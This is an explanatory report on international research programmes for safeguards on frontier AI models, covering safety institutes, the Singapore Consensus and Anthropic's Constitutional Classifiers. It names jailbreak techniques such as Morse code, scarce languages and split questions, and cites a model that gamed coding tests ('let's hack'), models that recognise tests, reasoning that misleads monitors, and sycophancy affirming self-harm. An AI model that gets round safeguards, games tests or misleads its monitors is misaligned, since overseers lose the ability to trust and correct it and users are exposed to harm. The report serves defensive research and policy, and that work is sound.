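# International research programmes on safeguards for frontier AI models

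## What a safeguards research programme is and who runs one

A safeguards research programme funds research on how to keep powerful AI models from doing harm, and shares the results with those who build, test or regulate such models. Governments began to build institutions for this work in 2023. Companies and non-profit funders have since added money, staff and access to models, and much of the work is now international. The computer scientists and diplomats involved sometimes use the same terms differently. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that governments had no agreed definition even of a "frontier" model.

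### The models and two kinds of harm

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, from summarising a report to running code. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time, so models lose the label as more capable ones appear. The broader term "foundation model" covers any model that a developer has trained on varied data so that others can adapt it to many uses. An old foundation model may be much less capable than current frontier models.

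A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what it has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reports that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer can then keep the weights private or release them. A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or a cloud provider, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The provider sees each request and can cut off a user's access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it, and the developer cannot recall it.

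AI models can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that somebody deliberately causes with a model's help, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. The two are harder to tell apart in AI agents, which plan and take actions with little human direction. For example, a stranger can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page while working for someone else may carry them out. The stranger is misusing the agent, but it can look misaligned to the user because it has stopped doing what they asked.

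### One harmful request, followed through a hosted model

A safeguard is a technical or operational measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI model. For example, a safeguard may be needed when a person with no laboratory training asks a hosted chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous pathogen.

The developer could first have acted to prevent this much earlier, when it chose the training data. A model trained on virology papers may be better at harmful biology, so a developer can filter such material out. Bengio and colleagues judge filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. But filtering datasets this large is expensive and error-prone. It can also make the model less useful to legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who needs knowledge from the same papers.

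If the model has the knowledge anyway, the next safeguard is to train it to refuse. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate well. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. They need an example of a failure before they can train against it, however. Attackers have put requests in Morse code or in languages that are scarce in the training data, and have split one dangerous question into several harmless ones. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that crowd-sourced attacks and collected more than 60,000 successful ones. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025,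 according to developers' own figures, though the rate had been falling slowly.

Filters check requests and answers independently of the model. One classifier, a program trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, checks each request before it reaches the model. Another checks the answer before the user sees it. If a cleverly worded request gets the model to produce laboratory instructions, the second classifier may still detect them. Filters need extra computing power, and some attacks get past them too.

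Each of these measures applies to one exchange at a time, so users can get around them by splitting a question across several exchanges. Account monitoring covers a user's activity over weeks. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes one company's routine, in which staff track which customers break the rules, set thresholds that trigger automatic action, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. Some misuse still leaves no pattern that a reviewer would notice. Enforcement can also penalise the wrong people, including safety researchers who send harmful requests to test the model.

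Finally, when someone gets past the defences, the company can close the account, study the method and update its classifiers. Because the company hosts the model, the update reaches every user at once. Anthropic's safeguards plan for its ASL-3 protection standard lists real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty (payment to outsiders who report a way past the defences), threat intelligence and rapid response.

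Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, sorts safeguards by purpose in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards, which would include refusals and filters, stop a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards deny that person access altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working as attackers learn, so the institute wants developers to reassess their defences regularly after release. The institute leaves out protection against theft of the model's weights, which it treats as a security matter.

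Engineers call this layering defence-in-depth, and its value depends on whether the layers fail independently. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If wording that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the figure stays close to one in ten. A developer cannot tell which case applies from a list of its safeguards, and finding out is a major purpose of safeguards research.

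If the same person downloads an open-weight model, there is no account to monitor and no provider to run a filter. Only the safeguards the developer built into the weights remain, and the person can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Misalignment poses a different problem, because there may be no harmful request to catch. Developers then use measures aimed at the model itself, such as confining an agent to a closed computing environment, monitoring the reasoning text it produces as it works, or requiring a human to approve its actions. A programme that funds only filters and refusals would leave the problems of open-weight models and misalignment mostly unaddressed.

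### Research, rules and declarations

A research programme has questions, money to pursue them, and results that it shares. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on misalignment, has all three. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) reports that the fund had over £27 million available and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities that scientists from 13 countries drew up, has questions but no budget. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that it is not a policy document. A company's internal safety team has questions and money, but it is part of a shared programme only to the extent that the company shares its findings.

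Regulation imposes legal requirements on developers. CSIS explained, while officials were still working out the details, that the European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved. A binding order can also take effect very quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic took its two newest models offline on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

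On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 political leaders endorsed. They asked for mandatory testing before release and for a possible new institution under the United Nations. The declaration is not binding and sets no technical threshold at which anyone would have to act (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

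Declarations, regulation and research still depend on one another. A declaration can commit governments to "robust" or "trustworthy" AI, and a regulator can demand it, but somebody has to work out how to measure robustness before a company can comply. CSIS criticised a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies for using both words without technical definitions. Bengio and colleagues observe in the Singapore document that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not help much if developers have no reason to adopt them. A programme's value therefore depends partly on who will use its results.

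### Why work across borders

The usual argument for international research is that the harm crosses borders. A person in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third, and once a developer has released a model's weights, copies can spread anywhere. Bengio and colleagues add a commercial argument, that a few notorious incidents in one place could put the public off the technology everywhere. Australia and Britain gave similar reasons for their 2026 agreement on joint research. "No country can tackle that alone," said the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, quoted in ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

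Institutes can also save time and money by dividing the work, because a good test for dangerous biological knowledge costs the same to develop whether one government uses it or ten do. CSIS weighed these savings against the demands of cooperation, mainly on the time of the few government staff who understand the subject and are also sought by many other international bodies.

Five American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain has no major AI developer of its own but has a well-known testing institute, and Canada is strong in research. The two governments cited these complementary strengths as a basis for the partnership they renewed in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) contains the partnership's text.

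These arguments support different conclusions. Cross-border harm is a reason to want good safeguards in every country, but not quite a reason to do the research jointly. Saving resources can justify publishing results, which a purely national programme can also do. The concentration of frontier models makes the strongest case for a joint organisation, because a team without access to a frontier model cannot test that model's safeguards.

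### Who does the work

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models, research their risks and write guidance. The British one calls itself the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Companies build the models, run the safeguards day to day and decide which outsiders may examine them, so a programme needs help from the companies whose work it checks. Universities supply many of the researchers and have no model to sell. Foundations and other non-profits can pay for work that no ministry or company has requested. Standards bodies turn findings into common procedures, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out to do with its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

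Government research agencies also fund programmes. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs one called Safeguarded AI. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Governments met at Bletchley Park in England and issued a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes, and the summit gave rise to the International AI Safety Report.
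- May 2024: At a second summit, in Seoul, the US commerce secretary launched a network of institutes.
- November 2024: Nine countries and the European Union formally founded the network in San Francisco. They had already finished a first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, and it showed that minor differences in method could change the results, according to Jackson (2024), in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.
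- February 2025: Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- April 2025: Scientists met in Singapore to agree on research priorities, and met again in May 2026 to revise them.
- December 2025: The network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
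- February 2026: The Alignment Project awarded its first grants.
- June 2026: The US directive cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models.
- October 2026: Narayan confirmed that the British institute was testing the latest generation of models, after reports that the White House had asked developers to withhold new ones from it. The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, also quoted the minister's warning to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology.
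- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI backed a declaration in Paris on independent testing and incident reporting. The French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

In three years the participants went from stating concerns to running institutes and awarding grants. Events in 2026 also showed that one government could interrupt the work by blocking access to the models.

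Anyone designing or judging a programme in these conditions faces two questions. The first is what a shared research agenda should cover, given that hosted models, open-weight models and agents need different safeguards and that rivals will not share everything. The second is whether a country or company should try to lead in safety as it tries to lead in capability, that is, to have the most capable models. Safety leadership can mean having better safeguards, doing the research behind them, or setting the standards that others follow. Britain openly wants a leading role of this kind, and its ministers present the Alignment Project as part of it. But a leader has some reason to stay ahead, which may make it reluctant to give its results away, as a shared programme requires.

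## Agreeing on what to research

Before a shared programme can fund anything, someone has to list the problems that matter, and competitors have to accept the list. Scientists from rival companies and countries drew up such a list, the Singapore Consensus, in 2025 and again in 2026. They also published their procedure, most of which a new programme could copy.

### How the drafting worked

Before the 2025 meeting, a planning committee of eight scientists wrote a consultation draft. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the committee started from the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and added proposals from about a dozen existing lists, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. The committee sent the draft to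 everyone attending. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds of written and spoken comments. Singapore AISI (2025), the country's AI safety institute, posted the result on 8 May, only 12 days after the meeting, so most of the text must have been written beforehand.

Three decisions probably made agreement easier. The drafters left out research on AI policy, where governments have more to disagree about. Their glossary records how they use each term without claiming that other definitions are worse. Contributors spoke for themselves and not for their employers, so a researcher at a company or ministry could join without committing the organisation.

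The 2026 edition followed the same procedure on a larger scale. Its steering committee had 14 members, including Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing; Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab; and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026. The contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. The final text came out in July.

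Bengio and colleagues describe the process without mentioning a vote or a rule for deciding when a point counted as agreed. The drafters had to judge that themselves. A topic's inclusion in the document therefore shows that the contributors found it acceptable, but not that each of them thought it important.

### Four areas of research

The 2026 edition sorts its topics into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience.

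Risk assessment means finding out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This includes measuring how much a model helps somebody who wants to do damage. Researchers can do this with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task, such as planning a biological attack, with the model's help and others attempt it without. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' performance. Somebody must then decide how much uplift is too much, and Bengio and colleagues list setting practical thresholds among the unsolved problems.

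Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does so. A typical question is how to state a goal so that the model pursues what the developer meant. To show why this is difficult, Bengio and colleagues cite a model that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

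Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Researchers in this area ask whether a weaker, trusted model can supervise a stronger, untrusted one. The question is already practical because developers use AI models to oversee other models inside their own companies, and nobody has verified that the overseers behave as intended. The drafters warn that a company may use better oversight methods to build powerful systems that people cannot monitor at all, so a funder should ask whether a project improves safety on balance.

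Societal resilience is the ability of institutions to withstand a harm, keep working and recover. If an AI model finds a serious flaw in software that hospitals and power companies use, how can defenders distribute a repair to all of them before an attacker exploits the flaw?

### Why resilience became a separate area

In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues treated resilience as part of control. A year later the drafters moved it out of that category, along with monitoring how AI spreads and what people do with it, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They report that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They also cite an estimate that the number of realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025.

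The change widens the range of people a programme might fund. A firm that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders for dangerous sequences without access to any AI model, and a hospital can practise working without its computers. Much of this is untested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes procedures for responding to cyberattacks as fairly mature, but it found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI. A programme that takes up resilience should expect to spend part of its money testing whether the measures help.

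Bengio and colleagues also single out three priorities as critical in the 2026 Consensus:

- preventing misuse and preparing for it, especially cyberattacks, sexual abuse images, and help with biological or chemical weapons;
- safety for open-weight models, which are approaching the capabilities of the best closed ones;
- tests and controls that still work when a model resists oversight or recognises that it is being tested, along with ways to check the AI models to which companies have delegated oversight.

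The drafters cover the day-to-day management of AI agents in a companion report. They think better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, which is less time than many funders need to choose among applications.

### What the International AI Safety Report does

Before anyone can set an agenda to fill gaps in knowledge, somebody must establish what researchers already know. The International AI Safety Report synthesises published evidence for this purpose and makes no policy recommendations. Its international advisers give only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues also sent the 2026 edition to reviewers in industry and civil society.

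Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly edition could not keep up with advances in AI. The team began to publish shorter updates between editions.

The 2026 findings on safeguards show why a drafter needs this kind of assessment. Almost all developers of leading models already use adversarial training, and attackers still often succeed, so funding more work on it may achieve less than funding a different technique. Developers have made little use in their products of interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, and experts disagree about its promise. Mathematical proofs of safety do not yet work for large models. Monitoring a model's reasoning text can reveal flaws in how it reasons, but a company could ruin this safeguard while trying to improve it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained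 to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead its monitors.

Some techniques need a new idea, some need a fair comparison with simpler methods, and others need rules for using them safely. A general recommendation to do more research on safeguards would therefore be poor advice in several of these cases.

The Report and the Consensus share some contributors, though, so when they agree, a reader should not count them as two separate groups reaching the same conclusion. Bengio chairs the Report and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, also worked on the 2026 Report.

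### The choices a drafter faces

Drafters have to choose between covering the whole field and ranking its research areas. The Singapore drafters mostly covered it, which includes every specialism and offends few people. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank 105 research areas. They asked specialists to rate each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning the chance that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, then multiplied the two averages. Forecasting new capabilities as models grow ranked first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, a product of 21.25 out of a possible 25.

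The ranking is less precise than it looks. The researchers invited 515 people and 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked topic, and four rated its tractability. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

The definition of tractability also shaped the result. Respondents rated access control (restricting who can reach a model and how) 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs longer and larger programmes. A foundation with $10 million might reasonably decide not to fund it, while a group of governments with $100 million might make it a high priority.

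The balance between present and future harms is harder to settle, because the evidence is so uneven. Acting early may waste money on the wrong measure, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. The International AI Safety Report has narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which were later dropped partly because a United Nations scientific panel was to consider the broader impacts. The Singapore priorities include both present and future harms, from chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions to AI systems that escape human control.

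The way a survey defines importance can decide which research gets priority without anyone noticing. In their survey, O'Brien and colleagues tied importance to harms that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. Research on preventing sexual deepfakes of children could score poorly under that definition, although the harm is already widespread. Bengio and colleagues cite a UNICEF finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had such deepfakes made from their pictures within a year.

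Finally, the drafters must decide how to handle disagreement. The Singapore drafters aimed to record points of broad consensus. They admit in their conclusion that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the topics, but they do not give the competing rankings. They also acknowledge that they wrote in English and that some parts of the world had no contributor. A funder would learn more from a document that included the rival views. O'Brien and colleagues published the spread of their ratings, and three of the ten areas with the widest disagreement concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure. Experts who disagree that much may know different things, so a funder could pay for a small study of the disputed point before committing to a large project.

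### A worked ranking

Suppose a programme can fund only one of three projects. The columns below show scores for the severity of the harm each project addresses, its neglect (high when companies are unlikely to do the work themselves), the chance of progress, and the value of sharing the results. All the scores and weights are illustrative and use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Project | Severity | Neglect | Progress | Sharing | Equal weights | Severity 55% | Neglect 55% |
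|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift study | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.95 | 2.35 |
| Measuring how far AI oversees AI inside companies | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 4.25 |
| Common form for reporting AI incidents | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

The uplift study gets a low score for neglect because companies already run such studies, and a middling score for sharing because some of the results could help an attacker. The project on how much of their safety work companies have handed to AI models scores high for neglect because few companies have a reason to publish this, and low for progress because outsiders would need internal data. The incident form is easy to design but is of little use unless many organisations use it.

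To get a total, multiply each score by its weight and add the results. With equal weights of 25%, the incident form wins. If severity counts for 55% and the other criteria for 15% each, the uplift study moves from last place to first:

0.55 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.95

If neglect counts for 55% instead, the project on internal oversight ranks first by a wide margin. Each project therefore ranks first under one set of weights, even though the scores are the same.

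Fairly small changes in the weights can change which project ranks first. If severity gets some share of the weight and the other criteria split the rest equally, the incident form leads when severity counts for less than 40%, the oversight project leads between 40% and 50%, and the uplift study leads above 50%. A committee could easily shift the weights that much in an afternoon's discussion, so members should fix them before seeing any scores to prevent anyone from adjusting them until a favourite wins.

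Trying several sets of weights can also help the committee find a project to agree on. The oversight project ranks first or second under every set here, so members who disagree about whether severity or neglect matters more might all accept it. But its low score for progress should concern them. Adding scores lets a project with almost no chance of success win on its other merits. A committee can guard against this by setting a minimum score for progress or by multiplying the scores, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

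### Is the list of any use without a ranking or a budget?

O'Brien and colleagues noted that none of the existing overviews, including the 2025 Consensus, tried to rank research directions explicitly. They feared that without a ranking, funders would favour the most visible laboratories and the prevailing ideas. The criticism is fair by the organisers' own standard, since they listed "identifying and prioritising" research areas as a key goal of the Singapore Conference on AI.

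The 2026 edition partly meets it. Besides naming the three critical priorities, Bengio and colleagues list the most urgent directions in each of seven policy areas, such as child safety and cyber misuse. But those priorities are so broad that a funder could fit most existing safeguards research under one of them. The drafters do not say which research should lose money so that other research can gain it, which a funder with a fixed budget needs to know.

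The lack of a budget is less damaging. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to run the process, calls the Consensus "not merely a list of ideas" and presents it as a shared roadmap and a common language for countries that want to work together. A list can serve those purposes without funding. The lack of money may even have helped, because contributors had less reason to fight over the wording when no grants depended on it. It is less clear whether the Consensus has changed what anyone researches. A year after the 2025 edition, the drafters reported that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. One document could hardly have reversed that, but the report gives no sign that agreement on topics brings in money by itself.

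A programme can use the Consensus to check that it has not overlooked a field. It will then have to do its own ranking, with its own budget and weights.

### Is the real shortage one of adoption?

If developers are not using the methods they already have, more research may be the wrong thing to fund. Bengio and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this objection themselves in the Singapore Consensus. They write in the summary that "many" recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, but in the chapter on development they say only that "some" likely were. They give no count, so the share is unclear.

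The objection is strongest for sexual abuse images. Some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs, while most closed models from reputable developers refused such requests. Bengio and colleagues say that the science of child safety is comparatively mature and that the main constraint is getting companies to standardise and adopt existing safeguards in a form that users cannot easily remove. They make a similar point about labels that identify AI-generated content. The labels are imperfect, but the largest barrier to their usefulness is that too few applications support them.

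The objection is weaker for problems that a company would still have after applying every known method. No developer has a reliable way to keep safeguards in place on an open-weight model, or to test a model that recognises the test. OpenAI's GPT-4o is a less clear-cut case. In April 2025 the company's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that the model flattered users excessively and affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Better use of existing tests might have revealed this, or OpenAI may have needed tests that did not yet exist.

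Researchers can also study why companies fail to adopt a method. Bengio and colleagues want to know which processes inside companies lead staff to leave safeguards out or apply them badly, and how auditors could check a model quickly when a release date is close. This fits poorly with their decision to limit the agenda to technical research. An engineer can make a filter cheaper to run, but finding out why a manager decided not to install it is work for people who study organisations. A programme that copies the technical scope of the Consensus may have no one qualified to answer that question.

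The drafters largely accept the objection. They write that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck, and that market incentives alone have failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had known how to mitigate for years. They want stronger incentives and accountability, and they ask policymakers in particular to increase transparency and reporting by frontier developers, which would also give researchers the evidence they lack. A research programme cannot impose such duties on companies, but it can ask every applicant to say who would use the method if it worked, and what has stopped those users from adopting the methods available now.

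## Researching safeguards against misuse of hosted models

Whether a company adds another safeguard to a hosted model depends heavily on the safeguard's drawbacks, so researchers measure these as well as the protection it provides. They count missed harmful requests, which get a harmful answer despite the safeguards, and false refusals, which are harmless requests that the system blocks, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a common drug. They also measure computing overhead, the extra computation that the safeguards use, which developers usually express as a percentage of what the model needs to answer. A developer can nearly always miss fewer harmful requests by accepting more false refusals or more overhead, so a claim that a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks means little without figures for both.

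### What refusal training leaves to other layers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples of such requests paired with refusals. They also include harmless requests on the same subjects, paired with proper answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse every request that mentions a subject such as poison. The model judges a request and answers it in the same process, so an attacker who finds wording unlike the training examples can influence both the judgement and the answer.

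*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared layers of safeguards by running prompts from a paid attack exercise through several versions of Anthropic's Claude. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. The rate was probably that low because the attackers, in trying to disguise their questions, had changed the meaning. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on the answers lowered it to 0.5%. The attackers had written these prompts for a system with every layer in place, so the figures compare the layers on hard cases and may not hold for everyday misuse.

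Refusal training can still improve. On OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI nevertheless runs classifiers alongside the model and later checks its records for misuse.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. Under the rules for chemical weapons, for example, a model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category, and the developers create more by translating, rephrasing and disguising them. They then train an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. The output classifier updates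 its score with every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, so it can stop an answer partway through. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data.

To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a field, so that a novice could use it for each step of a dangerous process. About 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total on ten test questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

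But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute and had rules for chemical weapons only. In an automated test, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute by 23.7%. The human attackers never tried this version, so the results of their 3,000 hours of testing apply only to the prototype.

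A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) presented the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They began with an "exchange classifier", which reads an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This was more robust than the older design but used 50% more compute, so they arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which makes the decision.

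In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activity while it writes. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attack attempts | Bypasses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
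|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A bypass counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version.

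The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came from something other than the new architecture. The evidence that the last step improved robustness is weak because it rests on a single bypass. If the final version were exactly as robust as the cascade, testers would still find at most one bypass in 198,000 attempts about half the time.

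Cunningham and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether layers fail independently. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that pairing also stopped more attacks. A programme could usefully fund such comparisons across companies, since a layer that works differently may add more than a larger copy of an existing one.

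False refusals can affect some users, such as university chemists, more than others, and average refusal rates do not show this difference. In 2025 the rise in false refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

### Why most alarms are false

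Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful requests but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so 99.1% of its 10,094 alarms are false.

If a developer adds a second classifier that detects 90% of harmful requests, also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the overall detection and false-positive rates depend on how the developer combines the two.

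| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier flags | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 99.1% |
| Both classifiers flag | 85.5 | 14.5 | 100 | 53.9% |
| Either classifier flags | 99.5 | 0.5 | 19,898 | 99.5% |

Blocking a request only when both classifiers flag it cuts false refusals a hundredfold but nearly triples the number of missed requests. It also takes little extra compute, because the second classifier reads only the 10,094 requests that the first one flagged. Blocking when either classifier flags a request misses almost nothing, but it doubles the false refusals, and the second classifier has to read nearly all the traffic. A developer who wants few misses from a cascade should therefore set the first stage to flag generously, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and use the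 second to clear the harmless cases.

Here too, it matters whether the classifiers make independent errors. If the second classifier makes many of the same mistakes as the first and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless requests that reach it, the cascade blocks about 3,000 harmless requests instead of 100.

Outsiders cannot tell from a published refusal rate how many refusals are false, because companies seldom publish how much of their traffic is harmful. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic blocks 500 requests in a million. If only 100 of the million are harmful, at least 400 of the refusals are false, even with perfect detection. If 500 are harmful, the refusals could all be correct. A research programme could ask companies to estimate the harmful share of their traffic, or to have people review a random sample of refusals.

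### Watching accounts and repairing bypasses

One alarm is weak evidence against a person, but several from the same account are stronger evidence. If the first classifier's errors are unrelated, a user who sends 50 harmless requests has a 1.4% chance of setting off three or more false alarms, while a user who sends five harmful requests has a 99.9% chance of setting off at least three alarms. Counting alarms over time therefore separates the two kinds of user much better than judging each request alone.

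False alarms often recur for the same users. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every day may set off an alarm every day, so a company that banned accounts based only on the number of alarms would lose some legitimate users. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual process for an imaginary developer. The developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and bans the account only if the requests continue. A human reviews the worst cases before anyone reports them to the police. The developer also checks customers' identities, because a ban achieves little if the user can quickly open a new account.

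A company can also vary its response without banning anyone. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and it improved how the safeguards use context from earlier conversations. Using that context may catch a person who spreads a project over many chats. But a mistaken flag could have lasting effects, since a wrongly flagged researcher now gets more refusals. Studies of false refusals should therefore follow accounts over time, because existing figures for single requests do not capture this harm.

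Once someone finds a bypass, the developer has to fix it faster than word of it spreads. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that runs a bug bounty and buys bypasses that a novice could afford on black markets. The developer adds these bypasses to its training data and updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours. A fix can undo an earlier one, so OpenAI runs regression tests, which check a new model against bypasses from previous rounds of testing.

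### How much effort a bypass takes

No developer has completely stopped determined experts from bypassing its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Testers therefore ask how much work a bypass takes. They reason that a safeguard that takes weeks to bypass will stop many people who would get past one that takes minutes.

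The best-known figure comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compared how two leading systems released six months apart handled requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second system's safeguards took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The UK government presented this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That reading is generous, because UK AISI does not say that one company built both systems, and two systems are weak evidence of a trend. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

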